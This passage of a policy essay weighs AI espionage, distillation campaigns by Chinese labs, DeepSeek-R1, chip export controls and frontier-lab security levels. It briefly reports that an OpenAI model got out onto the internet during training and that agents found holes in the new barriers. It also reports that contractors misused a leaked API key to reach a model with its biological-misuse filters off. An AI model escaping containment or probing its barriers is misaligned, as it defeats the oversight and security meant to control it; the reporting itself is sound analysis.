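The letter attributed the last campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, who used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Together the accounts averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but each averaged only about 26, as many as a busy ordinary customer might send. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. In the February cases it found shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and technical data that matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

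DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest but perhaps the most interesting. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where no program can score the answers, and DeepSeek had Claude score them, according to Anthropic. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produced examples of reasoning for training a model.

The American government has backed the companies' account. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He named no companies, but in September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six: the four in Anthropic's complaints, plus StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the six had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT,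 Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

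Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment and had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, either. The newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai read Kratsios's memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's progress, above all its open models. Neither response explains the fake accounts.

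The accusers have interests at stake. Anthropic has long supported export controls, and it argues that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that the controls have failed. It would also gain commercially if Washington punished its competitors, and it identified the companies from its own logs. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions on the distillers, but it conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one lab. The agencies' "critical core" is a much stronger judgement, and it came from a government that was already considering ways to penalise such companies.

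Still, the accusation is more credible than the claims about spies. It includes dates, numbers of accounts and technical detail, and several American companies report the same thing. The size of distillation's effect is less certain. Kratsios acknowledged that copying does not reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap. Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, while researchers would expect about 13 months based on computing power alone. If distillation accounts for all of that difference, stolen methods have contributed almost nothing. But good engineering, hired staff and stolen code would also shrink the gap, and it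 is hard to separate their effects from outside.

### Why guarding the weights doesn't stop distillation

A distiller works from a model's answers and never enters the lab's network or touches its weights. Punto Informatico notes that Alibaba obtained none of Claude's source code, weights or training data. It got only the answers that any customer gets. A lab could reach SL5, vet all its staff and put its research behind armed guards without stopping a distiller who had enough accounts. Aschenbrenner's security chapter calls for protecting weights and algorithmic secrets, but not a model's answers.

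Distillation calls for different defences. A lab can prevent it completely only by not selling the model, but it can also check who its customers are, look for coordinated accounts, show less of a model's reasoning, or alter answers to make them less useful for training. Each of these measures has drawbacks for honest customers, and some developers protested when Anthropic built such safeguards into its Fable 5 model.

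Distillation is also limited to models that a Chinese lab can query, so it cannot copy a system that an American lab keeps for its own use. Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, and a lab might well keep such a system to itself for months. Stealing it would require a spy or a hacker, so his security measures would be relevant.

Alibaba's distillation campaign is also fairly good evidence that it did not have the weights of the models it was querying. A company that had Claude's weights could run Claude on its own chips and ask it anything, without paying middlemen or leaving a trail in Anthropic's records, so it would have no use for 25,000 fake accounts. The campaign is weaker evidence about whether Alibaba had stolen training methods, because a lab that had stolen one would still want good examples to train on.

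### What Chinese labs could get without stealing

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that American labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years before his essays. Chinese labs publish too. The Just Security article cites an analysis of the Chinese AI industry which found that a few companies' gains spread to the others through published techniques and downloadable models. Chinese labs can therefore all benefit from what any one of them discovers or steals.

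China also has many skilled AI researchers. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, and that a growing share stay to work. Chinese companies can hire the others back. This is legal, but it can be hard to distinguish from theft, because engineers may remember details of unpublished methods that belong to their old employer, and no one can check whether they are using those or only their general skill. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to anyone with the secrets in their head. If American methods have reached China from inside the labs, hiring is probably the most common route, and it is the least likely to lead to a trial.

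Chinese researchers may also have worked things out for themselves. The best test of that is a model DeepSeek released seven months after the essays appeared.

### DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Aschenbrenner had said to guard this kind of method. OpenAI announced that the approach worked, but it did not publish the training recipe and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which rivalled o1, and Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. The Soviet Union had built Sputnik itself, so the comparison fits poorly with his assumption in 2024 that China was downloading American research every night.

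DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. It started with an ordinary language model and used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. During training, an experimental version wrote increasingly long reasoning, began to recheck its own steps, and raised its score on an American mathematics competition from about 16% to more than 70%. The training algorithm has the model write several answers to a question, then pushes it towards those that score above the group's average. DeepSeek had described that algorithm in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, four months before Aschenbrenner's essays and seven before o1.

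That earlier paper is the strongest reason to think that DeepSeek didn't need a spy. A lab that reproduced o1 from nothing in ten weeks might well have had inside help. Ten weeks is much more plausible for a lab that already had the algorithm, had been using it on mathematics, and had just learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked at large scale. Much like Joliot-Curie's 1939 paper on fission, the announcement showed competitors which direction was worth pursuing, and OpenAI could hardly have sold the product without revealing that much.

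Distillation may have helped China keep up. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. In February 2026 it told members of the House committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). The American agencies say the Chinese campaigns began by late 2024, when DeepSeek was finishing R1. In exchanges with reviewers that *Nature* published alongside the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from examples of reasoning written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying language model had trained on web pages, some of which would contain text from such models.

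Nobody outside DeepSeek can fully check that denial, and the company's later conduct, as Anthropic describes it, gives some reason to doubt it. But distillation transfers a model's abilities through its answers, which don't contain the procedure used to train it. OpenAI's data could have made R1 better without teaching DeepSeek how to do reinforcement learning. After R1, other developers could follow DeepSeek's published method.

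Either explanation is awkward for Aschenbrenner. If DeepSeek stole the method, it had done so by the time of its preview in November 2024, more than six months before his window opened, and urgent reforms begun in mid-2024 would have had very little time to prevent it. If DeepSeek found the method itself, a good Chinese lab could reach the secret within months, and guarding it would have achieved very little. He had written that China would be "stuck at the data wall" without such breakthroughs, but a way past it was public by the time his 12 months were up.

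A defender can answer that R1 revealed only the basic approach. Aschenbrenner told Patel that a lab also has to get many details right, and American labs have since kept improving their reinforcement learning without publishing how. Those later details may be very valuable, and they may have leaked. R1 shows that the basic approach was hard to keep from China, but it can't show that every later improvement was.

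### Why silence proves little

Good espionage leaves no public trace, so the absence of a proven theft is weaker evidence against stealing than it looks. How weak depends on how often such thefts come to light. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Chinese labs depend on stolen methods. If such a theft had an 80% chance of staying hidden, hearing of none should lower that estimate only to 44%. If it had a 30% chance of staying hidden, the estimate should fall to 23%.

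There are good reasons to think that thefts often stay hidden. OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI about the 2023 hack, and Ding copied files for about a year before he stopped. Distillation is also more likely than spying to enter the public record, however common it is. Distillers have to send their questions through the lab's own servers, which keep records, while an employee can memorise information without leaving any. Companies also have more incentive to report distillation, which makes them look like victims of foreign cheats, than to report a spy and have to explain why they hired him.

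However, the American government has become much more eager to expose Chinese theft since 2024, and its agencies have accused six companies by name. The FBI called Ding's the first conviction on charges of economic espionage related to AI. Prosecutors presumably chose a strong case, but it didn't survive the judge's review. Some evidence may be too secret to use in court, and would be more likely to leak to a newspaper or to Congress than to appear at a trial. Overall, the lack of public evidence should count only slightly against the theft explanation.

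### What each explanation would lead one to expect

A more useful question is which facts would be different if China had kept up mainly through theft from inside the labs.

| Evidence | If theft from the labs were the main route | If it were not | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of new methods | They appear in China with little earlier work behind them, perhaps before any American release | They follow American releases or grow out of the lab's own papers | R1 came four months after the o1 preview and used an algorithm DeepSeek had already published |
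| Use of American models | Little need to question a model whose weights the lab holds | Heavy distillation | Tens of millions of exchanges with Claude in 2026 |
| Level of Chinese models | Close to the best American ones, unless a shortage of chips prevents it | Months behind | About half a year behind |
| Insiders caught | Some with training methods or weights | Few, or with other material | Ding, with chip and data-centre designs |

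The first two rows are the most informative. A lab that depended on stolen methods would not usually have published the main algorithm months before its American rival released its product. DeepSeek could in principle have had the idea early and stolen the details later, but theft would then have supplemented the lab's own work. DeepSeek's heavy use of distillation is strong evidence against stolen weights and weak evidence against stolen methods.

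The quality of Chinese models is much harder to interpret as evidence about theft. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times China's computing power. With so much less, a Chinese lab that knew every American secret might still be half a year behind, so the gap doesn't rule out extensive theft. The evidence about insiders comes from one case, that of Ding, who was too careless to be a representative thief.

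The table treats theft as either the main route or not, but a Chinese start-up that distils heavily and a Chinese giant that recruits from Google could be keeping up in quite different ways. The evidence doesn't rule out a good deal of leakage through parties, job interviews and returning staff. With thousands of people holding important secrets and so little vetting, it would be surprising if nothing had got out. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that Chinese progress would have stopped, or slowed very much, without leaks.

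### How the prediction fared

Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that American labs would move beyond training on ever more text, and he foresaw the kind of method they would use. He also correctly predicted that China would have that method by mid-2026. Many people in 2024 would have disputed these forecasts.

Chinese labs obtained the key ideas earlier than Aschenbrenner predicted, but his argument requires that they did so through espionage, which has not been shown. The best-documented insider theft happened before the key methods existed and involved other technology. The best-documented copying was done through customer access. Reinforcement learning is the only method whose path into a Chinese model outsiders can trace in any detail. It seems to have come mostly from the developer's own research, with a strong hint from OpenAI's public announcement and perhaps some output from OpenAI's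 models, so the espionage claim is probably false in that case.

That weakens two of his premises, because China was able to invent the methods itself and did not have to take them from a badly guarded lab. Even if the American labs had adopted all his short-term proposals on the day the essays came out, DeepSeek would very probably still have released R1 seven months later, and Alibaba could still have sent its 28.8 million questions. A lock-down might have protected only the unpublished refinements made since 2024, whose value only the labs can judge, or models that they have not yet released.

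## Whether secrets are worth more than chips

Locking down the labs might still protect unpublished refinements, which could be very valuable. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that the coming breakthroughs would "matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster", and that protecting them was much more important than export controls on chips. In 2024 he could only guess how long American labs would stay ahead and how much computing power China would have. Researchers have since estimated both, and on most of their figures the chips are worth more than the secrets.

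### How far ahead the American labs are

The usual way to measure the lead is to take the best Chinese model and ask how long ago an American one was equally good. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. It found that American labs had built every leading model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Most estimates for 2026 fall between four and seven months:

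- In May, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind on average since January. Most of the strongest come from China. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score higher than the closed one and not just be statistically level with it.
- 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months for the best Chinese models, across dozens of tests.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June, four to seven months behind. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025.
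- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3, also on hacking, as of October.

These figures probably understate how far the Chinese models trail the American ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. American labs also keep some of their best models private, so the comparison omits those models.

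Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests. scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the 35 included no tests of hacking or of long documents, and very little mathematics. scaling01 placed Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index.

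That lag measures how long ago American models were as good as Kimi K3. For secrecy, a more useful measure is how long Chinese models will take to match today's best American model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match it about 8.6 to 11 months later. These projections extrapolate from a few trend lines, and Mythos's score on the index is an estimate. But if Chinese labs needed one of Anthropic's secrets to match Mythos, that secret would last most of a year on these projections.

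### Turning months into chips

Suppose that methods improve *g* times a year, and that a secret lasts *L* months before Chinese labs have it too. While it lasts, it is worth

*g*^(*L*/12)

times as much computing power. This is the conversion Aschenbrenner used, but he fixed the rate at half an OOM a year, or about 3 times. A higher estimate of the same rate is about 6 times.

MIRI estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing model falls much faster, by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. For example, in Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025, after a training run of about 6.6 × 10^25 calculations, a figure Epoch calls speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 after about an eleventh as many. A follower can save computing power in ways that a leader can't, such as by training on the leader's answers.

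The table shows what a secret would be worth at each rate, as a multiple of computing power. The last row shows how long a secret would have to last to be worth a multiple of 16, which is roughly the ratio of American to Chinese AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours.

| How long the secret lasts | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
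| 6.5 months | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 9.2 |
| 11 months | 2.7 | 5.2 | 12.7 | 42.6 |
| Time needed to equal 16 times the chips | 30 months | 19 months | 12 months | 8 months |

A secret that lasts six and a half months is worth less than the gap in chips at every rate. At Aschenbrenner's rate, it would have to last two and a half years to match the gap. Secrets are worth more than chips only in the last column, and only if they last more than eight months. That column is the least suitable for judging a lock-down, because part of a follower's rapid gain comes from published papers and the outputs of American models, which guards and clearances don't protect.

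Aschenbrenner ranked secrets and chips differently partly because he compared secrets only with the threefold effect of the export controls. The United States also has more money to spend on chips, and the whole gap is about five times as large.

The secrets are still worth protecting. At a rate of 3, a secret that multiplies effective compute by 1.8 turns a 16-fold advantage in chips into an advantage of about 29-fold in effective compute. Losing the secret would be serious, but most of the lead would remain.

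This changes if AI starts to do the research. Aschenbrenner expects algorithmic progress of five orders of magnitude a year in an intelligence explosion. At that rate, a secret would be worth 16 times the computing power after less than three months, and about 500 times after six and a half. His claim that secrets matter more than chips is therefore much more plausible for that period than for 2024 or 2026.

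### What the formula leaves out

The calculation treats the lag between American and Chinese models as the lifetime of a secret, but other things affect the lag, including any leaks so far and whatever Chinese labs have gained by distillation. Without any copying, the lag would be longer and the secrets worth more. If the lag were the 13 months that computing power alone would predict, a secret would be worth 3.3 times the computing power at a rate of 3, and 20 times at a rate of 16. But a lock-down would not add back the months that distillation saves Chinese labs.

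The lag also exists partly because China is short of chips. A Chinese lab may know exactly how to build a better model but have to wait for the hardware. In that case the lag remains even though the lab already has the secret, so the formula overstates the value of secrecy. These two errors run in opposite directions, and nobody outside the labs can say which is larger.

If a 16-fold gap in chips corresponds to 13 months, as figures from 80,000 Hours suggest, then the leading labs' effective compute grows roughly 13-fold a year from bigger clusters and better methods together. Half of that time gap is equivalent to 4 times the computing power, which matches the estimate 80,000 Hours quotes for distillation. If methods improve 3-fold a year, they account for less than half of the 13-fold growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

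The formula also assumes that secrets and chips are separate, although labs use chips to discover secrets. In Epoch AI's newsletter essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether labs with a tenth of the computing power can compete by being cleverer. He writes that labs use most of their computing power for experiments, partly because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Scarcity can push a lab to find efficient methods, as it did at DeepSeek. But Ho thinks richer labs are more likely to innovate faster, since they can run more tests and pay for the best researchers. The modern language model, the scaling laws and the reasoning model all came from OpenAI or Google.

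This is a better argument for Aschenbrenner's position than his own arithmetic, because a thief who copies a method also avoids repeating the failed experiments behind it. Suppose a Chinese lab uses three-quarters of its computing power for experiments and the rest for its final training runs. If it could learn from stolen notes everything those experiments would have shown, it could make its training runs four times larger. No theft would be that complete, and even a fourfold increase would not close a tenfold gap.

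Ho gives other reasons to doubt that a lab can catch up by copying. A lab that learns a rival's method on the day of release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival keeps improving in the meantime. American labs can also copy Chinese ones, particularly when the Chinese labs publish their work. He thinks distillation helps more than copying methods, and probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. He stresses that his evidence is limited and that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could overturn his conclusion.

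Secrets also vary greatly in value. *Are Open Models Catching Up*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. A frontier lab jumps ahead at the start of each era, and the others work out what it did and close the gap. A secret is therefore worth most in the first months after a new kind of model appears. This pattern fits Aschenbrenner's warning about the data wall, and a formula based on a steady yearly rate can't represent it. But the advantage lasts only until someone else finds the breakthrough, as DeepSeek did within months.

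Companies that would benefit from tighter security also stress the importance of chips. Anthropic writes that Chinese labs have world-class talent and that "compute constraints" limit their ability to keep up. It says they remain close because of loopholes in the export controls, along with distillation. The company favours stricter controls, but it also owns some of the most valuable secrets in the industry and could easily have emphasised protecting those over restricting chips.

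### A stolen researcher on a sixteenth of the hardware

A thief needs chips to get any use from stolen model weights. In 2024 most of the concern was about the chips China needed to train models. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a conversation with two experts on chip policy, one speaker argued that a Chinese lab could probably still find enough chips for training, which then took around 20,000. He thought export controls might have more effect later, when many people wanted to use the model at once.

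If China stole the automated researcher that Aschenbrenner most feared losing, it could run the equivalent of about 6 million researchers with a sixteenth of the US hardware, compared with his estimate of 100 million for the United States. Six million is far more than the number of people who do AI research today, but China would still start well behind the United States.

How far the thief would fall behind depends on what limits research. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, a millionfold increase in research effort speeds up progress only tenfold. Under a simple power law that fits those two numbers, a thief with a sixteenth as many researchers as the owner would progress only about 1.6 times more slowly. In a year, the owner would make ten years' progress and the thief a little over six.

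But the thief would also have a sixteenth of the computing power for experiments. If progress falls in proportion when both the researchers and their computing power shrink, the thief would be 16 times slower than the owner. In a year, the thief would make about seven or eight months of ordinary progress, while the owner would make ten years of it. The stolen model would then be of little use in the race. The outcome depends on how much AI researchers can learn from small experiments, which nobody knows yet.

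The ratio of 16 also compares countries, but the stolen model would belong to one company. If that company had a quarter of American computing power and Beijing devoted all of China's to the stolen copy, the ratio would fall to four. Beijing has not pooled its computing power this way, but it might if it had such a model, and Washington would probably respond by doing the same.

A shortage of chips protects the United States from losing a race to a thief far better than it protects anyone from a hacker with a stolen model. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at about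 $1,000 per release. A stronger model would cost more to run, but a state or a criminal gang could afford it.

### Models that anyone can download

Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall behind. Once the leading labs stopped publishing, he wrote, there would be "far more divergence" between labs, between countries, and between the proprietary frontier and open-source models. So far, the gap between open models and the frontier has stayed roughly the same. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months in early 2026.

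This is a problem for the whole argument for a lockdown. If a model nearly as good becomes free to download a few months later, guarding the original only briefly delays others from getting similar capabilities. A lead in computing power is also less of an advantage if capable AI is cheap and widespread, which weakens the case for a government project to concentrate computing power.

The openness of Chinese labs may help them keep up with fewer chips, without relying on espionage. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a cycle in which free models attract users, who improve the models and attract more users. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March. Luong argues that this cycle lets China innovate close to the frontier despite serious limits on its computing power. Chan told the House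 committee on China that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese labs also publish real innovations that American researchers recognise.

A good reply is that the frontier itself has stayed closed. No open model has led Epoch's index, and investors keep putting enormous sums into companies whose main asset is being ahead. The British and American testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, which set a new high for open models on hacking, and found that it trailed the leading American models "by a wide margin", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. AISI had already warned that its figure of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would match the latest American jumps in hacking ability.

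Both sides are partly right. Four to seven months is too short for a policy of permanent denial and, in ordinary times, too short to decide a contest between great powers. If AI research speeds up tenfold, it could be long enough to decide one. A lock-down designed to gain months is worth having only if that gain justifies its burdens.

Companies could also stop releasing open models. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed and that Meta has gone back and forth. If the Chinese labs stopped publishing their models, terrorists and small states would find it harder to get strong ones, but China would still have its own.

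### Selling the chips

The chips are the larger advantage on these figures, and Washington has been letting companies sell some of them to China. In April 2025 the government banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Months later it let them resume in return for a 15% fee, a deal discussed in *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim* (Miller, Heim and Schneider, 2025). By January 2026 it had also opened the way for sales of the much stronger H200.

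The H200 is only slightly more powerful than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). China's difficulty is making enough chips. Chinese companies such as Huawei could make only 5.3% as much as Nvidia in 2025, and forecasts put that share at 2.2% in 2027. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, is not allowed to sell them to China. China also makes too little of the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese memory, and that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

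American chips therefore make up much of what China uses, and 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two-thirds of its AI computing power by the end of 2027. Beijing told its companies to hold off buying the H200, but they have other sources:

- In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which fall just under the limits in the export rules.
- Smugglers relabelled some of the best AI chips with an invented brand. Their network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth.
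- Companies rent chips in data centres abroad, which the rules allow and which supplies more computing power than the other routes. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

These sales and rentals can reduce the American lead more than a leak would. If China's computing power doubled, the American advantage in chips would halve. At Aschenbrenner's rate of a threefold gain a year, losing six and a half months of secrets would reduce the lead by a factor of only 1.8. If China lost all the American chips it is expected to have in 2027, its computing power would fall by two-thirds and the American advantage in chips would triple, as much as a full year of secret methods would add at the same rate.

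Controls on chips are also easier to check than controls on what people know. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. No comparable figure exists for leaks, so a government can't tell whether locking down labs has reduced them.

Aschenbrenner's ranking may hold up better in the long run. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds little evidence that export controls keep a rival's chips behind for long, and recommends staying ahead through continued innovation. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less certain after that. By then China may make enough good chips of its own that methods would be a larger part of any American lead. But if AGI arrives by 2028,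 as Aschenbrenner expects, chips will probably still be the bigger advantage.

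## What locking down a lab costs, and how far the labs have gone

A lock-down that protects only a few months of unpublished work is still worth having if its drawbacks are small. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their security a good deal since 2024, but they are still much less secure than the guarded sites Aschenbrenner described. The remaining steps have larger drawbacks, because they slow research, exclude people and hide the work from the public.

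### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3. A lab at that level should be able to keep out criminal gangs but not a major state's intelligence service. Reuters said in a story published by Daily Sabah that it could not verify the report.

Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes two former officials by name. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

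Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Reviewers without that access may miss defences as well as weaknesses, so the rating could be too low or too high. But according to Faisal, Anthropic had already conceded in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described skilled insiders, and state attackers who chain together unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard.

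Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so by its own account Anthropic had spent more than a year running models that needed better protection than it could give them. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had several layers of protection and used AI in them. OpenAI did not dispute the rating in that reply.

The rating supports Aschenbrenner's main claim about the labs, that they could not keep out a determined state. It does not support his remark that they could barely stop amateurs, at least as of 2026. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2. If she and the newspaper's sources are both right, the labs climbed about one level in 19 months. At that pace they would reach SL4 in mid-2028 and SL5 in early 2030, though each level is harder than the one before. Aschenbrenner still expects superhuman AI researchers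 by the end of 2027.

### What the labs have tightened

OpenAI now has "tented spaces" and turnstiles in its offices, and separates private meeting rooms from public ones. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, sits on its board. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) takes these details from a Financial Times investigation. Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

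Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council that includes David Cohen, who was twice a deputy director of the CIA. By the end of November 2026 it had built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mathur. It planned to move more of its research into similar clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets.

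The company also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, with AI doing much of the searching. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious, but it does show how much a determined search could find. A foreign intelligence service with a good model could have been searching too.

Anthropic's share-offering documents give better evidence about infiltration than Coxon's 90% guess. The company told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more of them. Companies list many hypothetical risks in such documents, but this statement described something that had already happened, and the company could be sued if it were false. Anthropic named no country in the statement, which doesn't show that any of the applicants were hired.

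| What Aschenbrenner described in 2024 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data centres with no outside connection, under military-style guard | Anthropic has restricted clusters. Rosen still lists isolation from outside networks among the changes that labs need to make. |
| Secure offices for all research staff | OpenAI and Meta have closed off parts of their premises. |
| Clearances, integrity tests and constant monitoring | Anthropic vets and monitors staff itself, without government clearances. |
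| Strict limits on who knows what | OpenAI separates some teams, and Anthropic is moving more research into closed clusters. |
| Severe limits on outside software | Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own. |
| Regular break-in tests by the NSA | RAND assessed the labs without inside access. Rosen wants the government to give them expert help and classified warnings. |

These measures resemble the first stage of Aschenbrenner's plan, in which companies would guard their secrets as well as trading firms do. The labs have also begun some of the second stage, but without the state powers he thought it required.

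Some recent precautions guard against the models themselves. OpenAI stopped giving its top models live internet access during training after one of them got out onto the internet, and now trains them on a stored copy of the web. According to Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026), the company's own agents then tested the new barriers and found holes. Anthropic lists the security of its weights among its defences against a misbehaving model, which fits Thiergart's view that the same controls can stop both a spy and a model trying to copy itself.

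In the spring of 2026, a few contractors who labelled data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. They then used several models for purposes outside their work. One was Mythos Preview, which was open to them for about two weeks without its filters against biological misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. The contractors got the model's answers but not its weights, so the loss was smaller than the theft Aschenbrenner feared. But closed offices and vetted researchers would not have prevented it, because the contractors worked for other companies.

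### Why the highest level takes years

Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force with Phil Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In her talk *Security*, she described about 40 people from across the industry who want to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years, by about May 2028. She thought the work needed to happen in one or two years and that the field was already about three years late.

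Some of the equipment needed for SL5 doesn't exist yet. RAND wrote in 2024 that labs could not serve customers at SL5 without more research, and it recommended developing a device to hold the weights and control how other machines use them. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could serve customers at all at SL5. A lab that had to withdraw its best model would lose the income that pays for its chips.

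Software takes longer to secure. A research team relies on a huge number of programs, many of them maintained by volunteers, and a spy can hide something harmful in any of them. For SL5, RAND would have a lab accept only software that it wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable supplier. But a new internal tool has few users, so its flaws can go unnoticed for longer than those of a popular public one. Anthropic is using Claude to write replacements for outside software faster. If Thiergart is right that labs should treat their models as possible insiders, someone also has to check the code a model writes for the systems that guard it.

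Some of the experts RAND consulted thought its SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. A lab could therefore spend years and billions of dollars on SL5 and still not know whether it worked.

Thiergart proposes making the systems themselves much simpler, because every extra component gives an attacker another way in. She thinks companies would have to do this with the government, and suggests paying them indirectly, such as through cheaper power or exemptions from building rules once they reach a certain level.

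The Task Force's aim is narrower than a lock-down. It aims to let a lab move to SL5 when it needs to without working under SL5 rules in the meantime, which makes a large difference to the cost.

### How much slower research would be

Aschenbrenner gave the 10% slowdown only as an illustration, and people who work on the problem expect the strictest measures to slow labs by more. Neither Thiergart nor Rosen gave a figure, but Thiergart said the extreme separation of knowledge in secret government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", and Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating systems and limiting staff access could slow the development of models.

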